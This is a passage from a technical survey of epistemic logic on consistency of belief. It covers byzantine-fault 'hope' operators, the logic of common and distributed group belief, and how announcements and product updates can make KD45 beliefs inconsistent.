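Removing Bob's arrow at w makes his beliefs there inconsistent. Ann still believes he is consistent, because she considers only v possible, and both agents are consistent at v and at every world reachable from it. So at w it is common belief that both agents are consistent, even though Bob is not.

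Someone studying a model sees all of its worlds and tends to assume that the agents do too. *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery* (2023) illustrates this mistake with a three-agent model in which agent a has no accessible world at the actual world. Agents b and c cannot detect her inconsistency, because each considers only one world possible, and it is not the actual one. According to Schlögl and colleagues, the usual models implicitly assume that the agents have common knowledge of the model itself. They avoid this assumption by giving each agent a separate part of the model.

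Without Bob's arrow from v to u, both agents have consistent beliefs at w, but Ann believes that Bob's beliefs are inconsistent, because they are inconsistent at v. She is wrong about this unless Bob's arrow from w is missing too.

Removing Ann's arrow at u produces a subtler misunderstanding. At w, both agents are consistent and each believes that the other is, but Ann believes that Bob believes that she is inconsistent.

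### Ways to let agents doubt each other

The simplest way to allow these situations is to use K45_n, which does not require any agent's beliefs to be consistent. In their 2025 work on hypergraph models, van Ditmarsch and colleagues treat K45 and KD45 as two notions of belief, "merely introspective" and "consistent". The drawback of K45_n is that the agents' own beliefs can also be inconsistent. This can happen, for example, when an agent accepts a lie that she had already ruled out, as in some of the cases in *True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2018).

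Another way is to keep the agents consistent without assuming that they believe each other to be consistent. One takes K45_n models and requires each agent to have an accessible world from the actual world, but not necessarily from other worlds. This excludes the case where Bob is inconsistent at w and allows the other cases in the table. The formula ¬B_b ⊥ is then true at the actual world of every such model, but B_a ¬B_b ⊥ need not be, so necessitation fails for some valid formulas. When Ann does believe that Bob is consistent, one can add B_a ¬B_b ⊥ as a separate premise without making his consistency common belief.

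The truth of a formula at w depends only on w and the worlds reachable from it, so requiring seriality at all of these worlds restores KD45_n, even if seriality fails elsewhere in the model. *Consistency preservation and crazy formulas in BMS* makes a related distinction for models changed by new information. It gives conditions under which the whole changed model is serial, and also considers seriality in the parts reachable from a given world.

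Baltag and Renne's framework also allows different agents to have different axioms. Suppose D holds for Ann but not for Bob. Then Ann can believe that Bob is inconsistent, but a consistent Bob cannot believe this of Ann, since her consistency is a theorem and he believes all theorems. This would be a strange description of two ordinary people, though it might suit a reliable machine and an unreliable one. *Contextual Epistemic Logic* (2009) similarly combines agents with different theories of knowledge, such as sceptics and anti-sceptics, in one logic. It points out that someone who thinks his own theory of knowledge is the only correct one ought to expect others to reason by it too. In a mixed logic this expectation can be wrong, because other agents may follow different standards.

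A missing arrow can mean that an agent's beliefs are unspecified rather than inconsistent. Ardeshir and Ramezanian (2013), in *Epistemic Learning Programs*, describe two agents who are shown a green ball. Agent b sees that it is green and is aware that a, who is colour-blind, sees it as blue. Agent a sees a blue ball and has no idea what b sees, which might be a cube or an elephant for all a can tell. A KD45 model would have to include a world for each possibility, perhaps infinitely many. Ardeshir and Ramezanian instead use K45 models and give b no arrow from the world that a considers possible. On the standard truth clause, a would then believe that b believes everything. To avoid this, they give statements about b's beliefs no truth value at that world. They show that every agent's beliefs are then consistent and that KD45 is again the right logic, although the models are not serial.

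None of these repairs quite captures Ann's doubts about Bob and the shop. An inconsistent agent in K45_n believes everything, so the logic can represent her doubt only as much more extreme than it is.

### Faulty processes and the hope operator

This extreme form is useful in distributed computing, where processes, often on different computers, cooperate by exchanging messages. Some processes may fail, and the rest must still reach the right result. In the worst kind of failure, called byzantine, a process can depart from its instructions in any way, send false messages, and even have false memories of what it did and observed, possibly without being aware of it.

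To reason about such systems, computer scientists use an operator called hope, written H_i for agent i. (It has little to do with wishing.) The original definition used knowledge and a special atom meaning that i is correct, or in other words not faulty:

H_i φ ↔ (correct_i → K_i(correct_i → φ))

If i is correct, it hopes whatever it knows to be true on the assumption that it is correct. If i is faulty, the "if" part of the right-hand side is false, so the right-hand side is true for every φ, and i hopes everything, including contradictions. In *A New Hope*, van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and Kuznets drop the special atom and define "i is faulty" as H_i ⊥ and "i is correct" as ¬H_i ⊥. They therefore cannot use KD45_n, because its axiom D would make it impossible for any process to be faulty.

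The logic of hope is KB4_n. It consists of K, axiom 4 and axiom B, φ → H_i ¬H_i ¬φ, which corresponds to symmetry (if v is accessible from w, then w is accessible from v). If i has an arrow from w to v, then by symmetry it has one from v to w, and by transitivity one from w to itself. So each world is either a dead end for i or accessible from itself. At a dead end i is faulty, and at every other world i is correct and all its hopes are true. Unlike beliefs, then, an agent's hopes can be inconsistent, but if they are consistent, they are all true. H_i ¬H_i ⊥ is a theorem, so every process hopes that it is correct, including the faulty ones.

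Processes can be uncertain about each other's faults, as in a model with two worlds, one good and one bad. Process i is correct at the good world, where its only hope arrow is a loop, and faulty at the bad world, where it has no hope arrows. All other processes are correct at both worlds. No process can tell the two worlds apart, so at either world no process, not even i, knows whether i is faulty.

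Van Ditmarsch and colleagues define i's belief that φ as K_i(¬H_i ⊥ → φ), which means that i knows φ holds if i is correct. At the bad world in this model, i believes whatever is true at the good world, so the faulty process has consistent beliefs. A process has inconsistent beliefs only if it knows that it is faulty. Since this can happen, belief in this sense satisfies K45 but not KD45. A process always knows what it believes and can act on it, but it may not know what it hopes. The formula H_i ⊥ means that i is unreliable, not that i would assent to every sentence.

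Designers of such systems usually assume that at most f of the n processes are faulty. In the logic of hope this assumption becomes an axiom, which holds exactly when, at every world, at least n − f agents have an arrow leaving it. When f is 0, no agent can be faulty and every agent has an arrow leaving every world, so the axiom amounts to D for every agent and hope is the same as knowledge. Byzantine consensus, in which the correct processes must reach agreement despite the faulty ones, is impossible if n ≤ 3f, so a system that tolerates one byzantine process needs at least four processes.

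Two further axioms describe what byzantine processes can know. Under the first, ¬K_i ¬H_i ⊥, no process knows that it is correct, since its perceptions might be completely fabricated, like those of a brain in a vat. Under the second, a faulty process does not know whether any other process is correct or faulty. Together they imply that no process knows whether another is correct or faulty. If i knew that j was faulty, it would know that it had this knowledge. Since a faulty process cannot have such knowledge, i would then know that it was itself correct, which contradicts the first axiom.

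The second axiom is too strong if at most one process can be faulty. A process that discovered its own fault would then know that all the others were correct, which the axiom forbids, so no process could discover its own fault. Since a process might need to do so to repair itself, van Ditmarsch and colleagues use the axiom only when f is at least 2.

Processes can't identify the faulty ones, but they can still reason reliably because at most f processes are faulty. A correct process hopes φ exactly when it believes φ, so if every process hopes φ, at least n − f of them believe it. Similarly, if f + 1 different processes send the same message, at least one sender is correct.

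Other work uses the same representation. According to *A New Hope*, Goubault and colleagues independently proposed KB4_n for systems where processes can fail only by crashing, and defined a dead process as one for which K_i ⊥ holds. *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (2026) discusses hope for systems where calls between agents can transmit errors, and *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2024) builds on the logic of hope and knowledge to describe how a faulty agent can recover.

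Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch (2026), in *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency*, compare two ways to model a faulty agent. The agent can have an empty accessibility relation, or it can consider possible a state where p is both true and false. They think the second suits a byzantine agent that sends out unreliable information, and the empty relation better suits a crashed process. With an empty relation, one can no longer tell a lie from an error, and recovery takes more than correcting the facts, because the agent also needs a new arrow. Logicians often call an agent with no accessible world "crazy", but Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch prefer the distributed computing terms "incorrect" and "faulty".

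## Consistency of group beliefs

A jury can believe that a witness lied, and a government can believe that prices will fall. Epistemic logic has three standard ways of defining such a belief from the beliefs of a group's members. For a group G:

- E_G φ means that everyone in G believes φ.
- C_G φ means that φ is common belief in G, in the sense given earlier.
- D_G φ means that φ is distributed belief in G, so that it follows when the members pool everything they believe. (D_G with a subscript is this operator, and D alone is still the consistency axiom.)

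Each kind of group belief has its own arrows in a Kripke model. The group has an "everyone believes" arrow from w to v if at least one member has an arrow from w to v, and a distributed-belief arrow if every member has one. It has a common-belief arrow if a path of one or more arrows, each belonging to some member, leads from w to v. The truth clause is the same as for one agent, so a kind of group belief satisfies D exactly when its arrows are serial.

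A model from Ågotnes and Wáng (2020), in *Group Belief*, settles two of the three cases. It has a starting world s, a world t where it is raining and a world u where it is dry. At s, Ann's only arrow leads to t and Bob's only arrow leads to u. At t and u, each agent's only arrow leads back to the same world. Both relations are serial, transitive and Euclidean, so this is a KD45 model. At s, Ann believes that it is raining and that she and Bob commonly believe it is raining. Bob believes that it is dry and that they commonly believe it is dry.

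### What everyone believes

If each member's belief satisfies D, so does "everyone believes". If everyone believed φ and everyone believed ¬φ, each member would believe both. One consistent member is enough to prevent this.

When individual belief is KD45, "everyone believes" keeps K and D but loses both introspection axioms, 4 and 5. In an earlier model, Ann and Bob both believe that it is raining, but Ann wrongly believes that Bob thinks it is dry. Everyone believes that it is raining, but Ann does not believe that everyone does, so axiom 4 fails. Axiom 5 fails at the world Ann considers possible, where she believes that it is raining and Bob believes that both of them think it is dry. Not everyone there believes that it is dry, yet Bob believes that everyone does.

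### Common belief

Every member of a group believes whatever is common belief in it, so one consistent member is again enough for common belief to satisfy D. This is separate from the fact that, in KD45_n, the agents commonly believe that each of them is consistent. Common belief always satisfies axiom 4, because it is defined by paths along the members' accessibility relations, and joining two such paths gives another.

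Axiom 5 fails for common belief in the model with s, t and u. At s it is not common belief that it is raining, because Bob's arrow leads to the dry world u. At t it is common belief, because the only arrows there are loops. At s Ann considers only t possible, so she believes that she and Bob have a common belief that they actually lack. The absence of that common belief is therefore not itself common belief. This happens even though each agent can introspect on her own beliefs, because common belief also depends on what others believe.

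It is tempting to conclude that common belief among KD45 agents has the logic KD4. Thomas Ågotnes shows in *Common Belief Revisited* that it has more. He wrote it for a 2025 volume in honour of the logician Andreas Herzig, who had called the question of the exact logic the most important open problem in epistemic logic. Writing C for common belief among all the agents, one extra principle was already known:

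C(Cφ → φ)

It is common belief that whatever is common belief is true. To prove this, take any world v at the end of a path, and let the last arrow on the path be Ann's. Since her relation is Euclidean, she also has an arrow from v to itself. So if φ is common belief at v, φ is true at v. Axiom 5 gives a single agent the corresponding property, called conceit, and common belief retains this part of the axiom.

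Herzig conjectured that KD4 with this addition was the complete logic. Ågotnes shows that it is not, because there is a further axiom that depends on the number of agents. Write Ĉφ for ¬C¬φ, which is true when some path leads to a world where φ is true, so that common belief leaves φ open. For two agents the axiom is equivalent to this formula:

(Ĉφ₁ ∧ Ĉφ₂ ∧ Ĉφ₃) → Ĉ((Ĉφ₁ ∧ Ĉφ₂) ∨ (Ĉφ₁ ∧ Ĉφ₃) ∨ (Ĉφ₂ ∧ Ĉφ₃))

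If common belief at w leaves three things open, some path from w leads to a world where common belief leaves at least two of them open. The proof uses the pigeonhole principle:

1. Suppose paths from w lead to worlds t₁, t₂ and t₃, where φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are true respectively.
2. Each path starts with an arrow of Ann's or of Bob's. With three paths and two agents, two paths must start with the same agent's arrow. Say that the paths to t₁ and t₂ start with Ann's arrows, which lead to x₁ and x₂.
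3. Ann's relation is Euclidean, so she has an arrow from x₁ to x₂ and one from x₁ to itself.
4. From x₁ one can therefore reach t₂ by way of x₂. One can also reach t₁, by the rest of the original path or, if x₁ is t₁, by the loop.
5. So Ĉφ₁ and Ĉφ₂ are both true at x₁, which is reachable from w.

With three agents the formula can be false. Suppose that from the starting world Ann's only arrow leads to a world with rain, Bob's to one with snow and Carol's to one with sunshine, and that at each of these three worlds every agent's only arrow leads back to the same world. Common belief leaves all three kinds of weather open at the starting world, but only one at each of the others. KD4 and C(Cφ → φ) hold in this model, so the two-agent axiom does not follow from them.

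For n agents, the axiom concerns n + 1 formulas, and the proof is the same. The number of agents therefore affects the logic of common belief even in a language with no operators for individual belief. This is hard to see in the usual axiom systems because they characterise common belief through its connections with individual belief.

### Why the list of axioms is complete

To show that no further axioms are needed for two agents, Ågotnes takes any formula consistent with the axioms and constructs a KD45 model with a world where it is true. He starts from the canonical model, whose worlds are the maximal consistent sets of formulas (consistent sets that would become inconsistent if any other formula were added). This model has one kind of arrow, for common belief. He then replaces these arrows with arrows for Ann and Bob, so that paths of the new arrows lead to the same worlds as the old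 arrows did.

By C(Cφ → φ), every world that an arrow leads to has a loop. Suppose one of Ann's new arrows leads to such a world x. Ågotnes replaces x with several copies, one for each arrow leaving x, and gives Ann arrows between all of the copies. Each copy keeps only its own outgoing arrow, which now belongs to Bob. He then does the same to the worlds that Bob's arrows lead to, with the agents' roles exchanged, and keeps alternating. Ann's arrows from the copies of x lead only to copies of x, so her relation is transitive and Euclidean there. The same holds for Bob's relation in the next cluster.

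The starting world needs different treatment because it may have no loop. It may also have arrows to infinitely many worlds, but only finitely many of them matter, since a formula has finitely many subformulas. If three or more matter, the counting axiom guarantees a world, accessible from the start, that has arrows to two of them. This world replaces those two. Repeating the step leaves at most two worlds, one for Ann and one for Bob, and by transitivity, paths through them reach all the others.

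The same construction works for any fixed number of agents greater than one. For a single agent, common belief is her own belief, so its logic is KD45. If the number of agents is not fixed, the logic does not include the counting axiom and is the one Herzig conjectured. If the members' beliefs satisfy only K45, common belief no longer satisfies D but still satisfies the other axioms, so the counting axiom and C(Cφ → φ) do not depend on the members' beliefs being consistent.

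### Distributed belief

Distributed belief does not inherit D. At s in the first model, Ann believes p ("it is raining") and Bob believes ¬p. The set of worlds accessible to Ann is {t}, and the set accessible to Bob is {u}. Their intersection is

{t} ∩ {u} = ∅

so the pair has no distributed-belief arrow from s. As at any dead-end world, Ann and Bob therefore have distributed belief in p, in ¬p and in everything else, though each of them is consistent. The same happens in any model where Ann believes p and Bob believes ¬p, since p is true at all of her accessible worlds and at none of his. Knowledge does not have this problem, because the actual world is accessible to every agent who has knowledge in the sense of S5, and so it is always in the intersection.

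Agents' combined beliefs can be inconsistent even when the agents agree about the facts. In the earlier model, Ann and Bob both believed that it was raining, but Ann believed that Bob thought it was dry. Bob, being introspective, believed that he thought it was raining. They disagreed about Bob's beliefs, so no world was accessible to both of them.

Two principles about pooling beliefs show that distributed belief can violate D. First, the distributed belief of a group with one member is that member's belief. Second, a larger group has distributed belief in whatever a smaller group inside it does (monotonicity). Suppose that Ann believes p and Bob believes ¬p. By these principles, the pair has distributed belief in both p and ¬p, which D rules out. So if distributed belief satisfied D, no two people could ever disagree.

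The 1995 hardcover edition of *Reasoning About Knowledge*, a standard textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, mistakenly included D for distributed belief in its axioms for KD45 agents. Ågotnes and Wáng point out the error, which a later paperback edition appears to have corrected. They also prove the completeness of a sound system that has KD45 for each agent, K45 for each group, and the two principles about pooling.

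### Which properties survive

Ågotnes and Wáng worked out which standard axioms each group notion inherits from individual belief. Some of their results appear below. Axiom B is the symmetry axiom from the logic of hope. Stated for belief, it is φ → B_a ¬B_a ¬φ.

| Individual belief | Everyone believes | Common belief | Distributed belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| KD | KD | KD4 | K |
| KD4 | KD | KD4 | K4 |
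| KD5 | KD | KD4 | K5 |
| KDB | KDB | S5 | KB |
| KD45 | KD | KD4 | K45 |
| K45 | K | K4 | K45 |
| S4 | KT | S4 | S4 |
| S5 | KTB | S5 | S5 |

In every row where individual belief satisfies D but not T, distributed belief does not satisfy D, but the other two notions do. The entries list only the standard axioms, so the KD4 entry for common belief omits C(Cφ → φ) and the counting axiom.

Even when every member's beliefs are KD45, none of the three notions of group belief is KD45. Ågotnes and Wáng conclude that what logicians call group belief is, strictly speaking, usually not belief. This seems a minor problem for common belief, since a group can have definite and useful opinions without being aware of all of them. The problem is more serious for distributed belief, which gives no information about what the group thinks as soon as two members disagree.

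Some logicians define common belief with paths of zero or more arrows instead of one or more. It then always satisfies S4 or S5, and therefore D. But this definition also requires common belief to be true, which is hard to accept for agents who can all be wrong.

### Pooling beliefs that conflict

Lindqvist, Velázquez-Quesada and Ågotnes (2022), in *Cautious Distributed Belief*, give a three-agent example that is useful for comparing repairs. Let p be "it is raining" and q "the shop is open". The agents consider these worlds possible at the actual world w₁:

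| World | Weather | Shop | Who considers it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ (actual) | Rain | Open | Bob and Carol |
| w₂ | Rain | Closed | Ann |
| w₃ | Dry | Open | Bob |
| w₄ | Rain | Closed | Carol |

Ann believes that it is raining and the shop is closed. Bob believes that the shop is open and has no view on the weather, and Carol believes that it is raining and has no view on the shop. Only w₁ is compatible with both Bob's and Carol's beliefs, so they have distributed belief that it is raining and the shop is open, which neither believes alone. Ann disagrees with Bob about whether the shop is open, and with Carol about whether Carol has an opinion on it. At w₂, which Ann considers possible, everyone believes that the shop is closed, while at w₄, which Carol considers possible, Carol is undecided. The distributed belief of all three is inconsistent.

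One way to repair this is to rank the agents by reliability, as Liau does in *A Modal Logic Framework for Multi-agent Belief Fusion*. The agents' beliefs are combined in order of rank, leaving out any agent whose beliefs conflict with those already included. Suppose Bob ranks highest, then Ann, then Carol. Ann's beliefs conflict with Bob's, so they are left out. Liau's "level cutting" strategy also discards everyone ranked below her, leaving only Bob's beliefs. "Level skipping" leaves out only Ann, so Carol's beliefs are added to Bob's and the group believes that it is raining and the shop is open. The group's beliefs are consistent if the most reliable agent's are.

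Liau discards all of an agent's beliefs because of one conflict, since keeping some of them would make the result depend on how the beliefs are written. Suppose an agent believes r and believes s, and a more reliable agent believes that at least one of them is false. One might keep r and drop s, but if the first agent's beliefs are written as the equivalent single belief r ∧ s, dropping it leaves nothing. *Graded Distributed Belief* (2025) starts instead from belief bases, the formulas that each agent explicitly accepts. It merges the members' graded bases and computes from the result how strongly the group believes something.

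Lindqvist and colleagues do not need a ranking. They call a subgroup consistent at a world if its members have at least one accessible world in common, and maximally consistent if it is consistent and adding any other member of the group would make it inconsistent. In the example, the maximally consistent subgroups are Ann by herself, and Bob with Carol. A group has cautious distributed belief in φ if every maximally consistent subgroup has distributed belief in φ. Ann considers only w₂ possible, and w₁ is the only world that Bob and Carol both consider possible. It is raining at both worlds, so the three agents cautiously believe that it is raining. The shop is open at only one of them, so they have no cautious belief about whether it is open.

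Cautious belief satisfies D whenever at least one member is consistent, because that member belongs to some maximally consistent subgroup, and at least one world is compatible with that subgroup's combined beliefs. Cautious belief is not monotonic. Bob and Carol cautiously believe that the shop is open, but when Ann joins them, the group no longer does. Cautious belief also fails both introspection axioms. In the earlier model where Ann misjudged Bob, each of them alone is a maximally consistent subgroup, and both believe that it is raining, so the pair cautiously believes that it is raining. At the world Ann considers possible, Bob believes that it is dry, so the pair does not cautiously believe that it is raining there. The pair therefore cautiously believes that it is raining but does not cautiously believe that it has this belief.

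*Variations on distributed belief* (Lindqvist, Velázquez-Quesada and Ågotnes 2024) adds a bold version, in which a group believes φ if at least one of its maximally consistent subgroups has distributed belief in φ. In the example, the three agents boldly believe that it is raining, since both subgroups have distributed belief in this. They also boldly believe that the shop is closed, because of Ann, and that it is open, because of Bob and Carol. But they do not boldly believe that it is both open and closed, because no consistent subgroup has distributed belief in a contradiction.

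The two forms of D are not equivalent for bold belief, which is not a normal modal operator because agglomeration fails. If B stands for the group's bold belief, ¬B⊥ always holds, but Bφ → ¬B¬φ can fail. Bold belief is monotonic, because any consistent subgroup of a group is also a consistent subgroup of any larger group that contains it. By the argument about disagreement, it therefore cannot satisfy the pair form of D. For KD45 agents, bold belief satisfies axiom 4 but not axiom 5. Cautious belief seems the better model of what a group can responsibly assert, while bold belief is more like a list of the positions that some consistent subgroup would defend.

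If every agent's accessible worlds include the actual world, the group's combined beliefs are always consistent, and standard, cautious and bold distributed belief are the same.

### Letting the latest observation win

*Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2024) takes another approach, designed for automated planning, where a program searches for actions that reach a goal. Its group justified perspective model uses a sequence of states instead of a set of possible worlds. An agent believes a variable still has the value she last saw unless she has evidence that it has changed. A group's distributed belief uses the value seen most recently by any member.

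Suppose two variables x and y change over three moments, from (1, 2) to (3, 4) to (5, 6). Agent a sees both at the first moment, b sees y at the second, and c sees x at the third. The group ends up believing that x is 5 and y is 4, which is consistent but wrong about y. Agent a alone still believes that x is 1 and y is 2, so monotonicity fails here too.

Hu and colleagues prove that this distributed belief satisfies all the axioms of KD45. In their proof, they imagine an extra agent who sees whatever any member sees. The group's distributed belief is that agent's individual belief, for which KD45 holds. They also prove K and D for "everyone believes", and K, D and 4 for common belief.

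Their main example shows how common belief can arise without common knowledge. A box contains the number 2. Agent a looks inside and steps away, a hidden agent subtracts one, and then b looks. Each sees when the other is looking, but they never look together. So they cannot have common knowledge that the number is below 3, but they do commonly believe it. Agent a believes the number is 2, b believes it is 1, and their distributed belief is that it is 1.

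In one test, the planner had to reach a state in which agent a believed it was common belief that the number was 2, while agent b believed it was common belief that the number was 1. It found a four-action plan. The resulting beliefs have the same pattern as Ann's and Bob's at s in the counterexample to axiom 5.

This model can resolve conflicts without ranking the agents because each belief comes from an observation made at a definite time. A Kripke model does not include these times. Recency can settle a disagreement about a number in a box, but not one between two doctors who read the same scan differently.

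### Majority belief

A group could also believe whatever most of its members believe. Suppose a committee of three considers whether a candidate can teach (p), whether she can do research (q), and whether she can do both (p ∧ q).

| | p | q | p ∧ q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's beliefs are consistent, but one majority believes that the candidate can teach, another that she can do research, and a third that she cannot do both. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

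The surprising thing about this case is that majority belief satisfies D in both forms. Two majorities of the same committee always share a member, so if most members believed φ and most believed ¬φ, someone would believe both. Nor can most members believe ⊥ if all of them are consistent. What fails is agglomeration. Without it, D rules out contradictory pairs of beliefs but not a set of three that cannot all be true. (Whether one person can rationally hold such a set is a separate dispute.)

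Requiring a larger majority does not solve the problem in general. Suppose a committee of n members votes on n statements, and each member rejects a different one and accepts the rest. Every statement gets n − 1 votes, but all n members reject the conjunction. Only unanimity, where the group believes exactly what every member believes, avoids the problem for every set of statements.

Members can also vote on possible worlds instead of statements. In *The Dynamics of Group Knowledge and Belief*, Ågotnes (2019) notes that distributed belief gives every member a veto, since the group excludes any world that even one member rules out. He finds this reasonable for knowledge, where nobody rules out a world wrongly, but very credulous for belief. In his generalised version, the group considers a world possible if at least k members do. This is distributed belief when k is the size of the group and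 "everyone believes" when k is 1, with majority belief in between.

Voting on worlds restores agglomeration, but D can fail. Each of the three committee members considers a single world possible, and each a different one, so with k = 2 the group considers no world possible and believes everything. D is guaranteed only when k = 1, because consistent members may have no accessible worlds in common. With k = 1, the committee believes only that the candidate can teach or do research.

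## When new information makes beliefs inconsistent

An agent whose beliefs satisfy D may violate it after learning something that conflicts with them. Dynamic epistemic logic studies such changes by treating each piece of information as an operation that turns one Kripke model into another. The standard operations always turn a K45 model into another K45 model, but they can turn a KD45 model into one where D fails.

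### How a true announcement breaks D

The formula [!φ]ψ means that ψ holds after a true public announcement of φ. At a world where φ is true, we evaluate it by deleting every world where φ is false, along with all arrows to and from those worlds, and checking whether ψ is true at the same world in the remaining model. At a world where φ is false, nobody can truthfully announce φ, so [!φ]ψ counts as true.

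Updating beliefs by deleting worlds works well for an undecided agent. Suppose it is raining and Ann considers both a rainy world and a dry one possible. The announcement that it is raining deletes the dry world, so she then believes that it is raining.

A true announcement can make a mistaken agent's beliefs inconsistent. In the earlier two-world model, it is dry at the actual world w, but Ann considers only the rainy world v possible. The announcement that it is dry deletes v, and with it her only arrow from w, so she then believes every formula. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) uses the same example.

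An axiom of public announcement logic shows exactly when this happens:

[!φ]B_a ψ ↔ (φ → B_a [!φ]ψ)

Put ⊥ in place of ψ. No contradiction is true after any announcement, so [!φ]⊥ holds only when nobody can truthfully announce φ, that is, when φ is false. The axiom becomes

[!φ]B_a ⊥ ↔ (φ → B_a ¬φ)

A true announcement of φ makes Ann's beliefs inconsistent if and only if she already believed ¬φ. This never happens in S5, because all beliefs in S5 models are true.

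Lies can also make beliefs inconsistent. To model them, van Ditmarsch uses a version of the update that keeps all the worlds and deletes only the arrows leading to worlds where φ is false. For true announcements the two versions give the same beliefs, but this one also makes sense when φ is false and the audience accepts it anyway. Suppose it is dry at w and Bob's only arrow from w is a loop, so he correctly believes that it is dry. If he accepts the lie that it is raining, the update deletes this arrow and he believes everything.

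### Product update

Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki introduced action models in 1998 to represent messages that do not reach everyone. An action model looks like a Kripke model, with possible actions in place of worlds. Each action has a precondition, a formula that must be true for the action to happen. An arrow for Ann from action e to action f means that when e happens, she thinks f may be what is happening.

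The product update combines a Kripke model with an action model:

- Its worlds are the pairs (w, e) such that the precondition of e is true at w.
- Ann has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) if she has one from w to v and one from e to f.
- The atoms true at (w, e) are those true at w.

A public announcement of φ is an action model with one action, which has precondition φ and a loop for every agent. If someone whispers to Ann that it is raining and Bob doesn't notice, the action model has two actions. The whisper has precondition p ("it is raining"), and "nothing happens" has the trivial precondition ⊤. Ann has a loop at each action, and Bob's arrow from each action leads to "nothing happens".

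Suppose that it is raining and that Ann and Bob were both undecided about this before the whisper. The new model has three worlds: rain with the whisper, rain without it, and dry weather without it. Ann believes that it is raining in the first world. Bob considers only the other two possible there, so he is still undecided and wrongly believes that Ann is too. Both agents' beliefs are consistent.

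### Why seriality is the condition that fails

Van Eijck's *Dynamic Epistemic Logics* uses a general theorem of model theory to explain why updates preserve the other conditions of KD45 but not seriality. A product update forms all pairs of worlds and actions, and then keeps only the pairs in which the world satisfies the action's precondition. A first-order condition survives both operations if and only if it is equivalent to a universal Horn sentence. For accessibility relations, such a sentence is about all worlds and has the form "if these arrows exist, then this arrow exists", with at most one arrow in the "then" part. Transitivity and the Euclidean condition have this form, and so does reflexivity, with an empty "if" part.

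Such conditions survive because an arrow exists in the product exactly when the corresponding arrows exist in both the Kripke model and the action model. If both models are transitive and the product has arrows from x to y and from y to z, then both models have the arrows corresponding to one from x to z, so the product has that arrow too. Deleting pairs afterwards preserves these conditions, because they apply to every choice of worlds and the remaining pairs keep the arrows between them.

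Seriality requires that certain worlds exist, so deleting worlds can break it. The product alone preserves seriality, because if Ann has arrows from w to v and from e to f, she also has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f). But if f's precondition is false at v, the restriction deletes (v, f). In Ann's case, the deleted pair is the rainy world and the announcement that it is dry.

Van Eijck calls this a "glitch" in updating belief models. Because the theorem holds in both directions, restating seriality in an equivalent form would not avoid it. S5 models avoid the problem because they are reflexive, and updates preserve reflexivity, which implies seriality.

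The problem would also disappear if every precondition were trivial, since the update would then delete nothing. Son, Pontelli and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the KD45n Property of a Kripke Model*, attribute a result of this kind to Herzig, Lang and Marquis, who assume that agents can always carry out every action. Son and colleagues find this unrealistic, because nobody can open a locked door without a key.

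### Accepting inconsistent agents

Updating a K45 model with a K45 action model always gives another K45 model, so the simplest fix is to use K45 and accept that agents sometimes end up believing everything. No later product update can make such an agent's beliefs consistent again, because an agent has an arrow from (w, e) only if she already had one from w. After hearing that it is dry, Ann therefore believes everything, whatever she learns later.

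One advantage of K45 is that agents can talk about their inconsistency. Van Ditmarsch illustrates this with a riddle. Anne and Bill each receive a natural number, and they have common knowledge that the numbers are consecutive. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3, so she thinks he has 1 or 3, and he thinks she has 2 or 4. Anne lies to him, "I know your number." At this stage she could know it only if she had 0, since Bill's number would then have to be 1. If Bill had 1, he would consider 0 possible and believe her. But he has 3 and has already ruled out 0, so her announcement removes all his arrows.

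Bill replies, "That's a lie." One can treat this as the end of the game, or as a further announcement whose content is B_b ⊥. Read as an announcement, it is true at the actual world, where Bill has no arrows left, and false at the world where he has 1, because there he believed Anne. Anne had considered both worlds possible, so she learns from his reply that he has 3. In KD45 no such reply could be true. Bill could also be lying. If Anne had 0 and Bill had 1, her statement would be true, and his reply would make her beliefs inconsistent.

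### Restricting the updates

Another approach keeps KD45 by allowing only updates that preserve it. This requires, by the definition of the product, that whenever an action e can happen, each agent considers possible some action f whose precondition she has not ruled out. For a public announcement of φ, this means that if φ is true, no agent believes ¬φ.

In *Consistency preservation and crazy formulas in BMS* (the initials stand for Baltag, Moss and Solecki), Guillaume Aucher calls a formula crazy if its public announcement makes at least one agent's beliefs inconsistent. "It is dry, but Ann believes that it is raining" has this effect on Ann whenever it is true, because she believes that it is raining and so believes that the sentence is false. The Moore sentence "it is raining, but Ann does not believe it" need not have this effect. If she has no view on the weather, she comes to believe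 that it is raining. Avoiding crazy formulas keeps Ann's beliefs consistent, but it also prevents anyone from telling her that she is wrong about the rain.

Son and colleagues look for a condition that lasts through a whole sequence of actions, because a planning program has to predict what everyone will believe after each step. They call a model semi-reflexive if, at every world, each agent considers possible at least one world with the same facts. In such a model, agents can be wrong about each other's beliefs but not about facts. Ann's model is not semi-reflexive, because at the dry world she considers only a rainy one possible.

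The actions must also be "primitive". Their preconditions may concern only facts, and the agents' arrows between them must be serial, transitive and Euclidean. Also, if an agent has an arrow from an action e to a different action f, either she has a loop at e, or f has a trivial precondition and neither e nor f changes any facts. Son and colleagues prove that a primitive update of a semi-reflexive KD45 model gives another such model, so the model remains KD45 after any number of primitive updates.

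To see why, suppose e happens at w. By semi-reflexivity, Ann has an arrow from w to some world v with the same facts as w.

- If she has a loop at e, then e's precondition is true at v too, because it concerns only facts. So (v, e) exists, and she has an arrow to it.
- If she has no loop at e, she has an arrow from e to an action f with a trivial precondition, so (v, f) exists and she has an arrow to that.

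In both cases she considers a world with the right facts possible. True announcements of facts, public or private, qualify as primitive, and so do observations. Lies do not, because they are meant to produce false beliefs about facts.

Beliefs can also become inconsistent after a change that someone fails to notice. In an example from Son and colleagues, three agents are in a room with a coin in a closed box. Someone opens the box, but the third agent doesn't notice and still believes it is closed. If someone then truthfully announces that the box is open, his beliefs become inconsistent. All the agents' beliefs were correct at the start, so beginning with an S5 model is not enough to prevent this. The problem disappears if the third agent suspects that somebody may have opened the box, because he then considers both possibilities. But this would require agents to suspect every change that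 could happen without their noticing, which few people do.

### Sceptical agents

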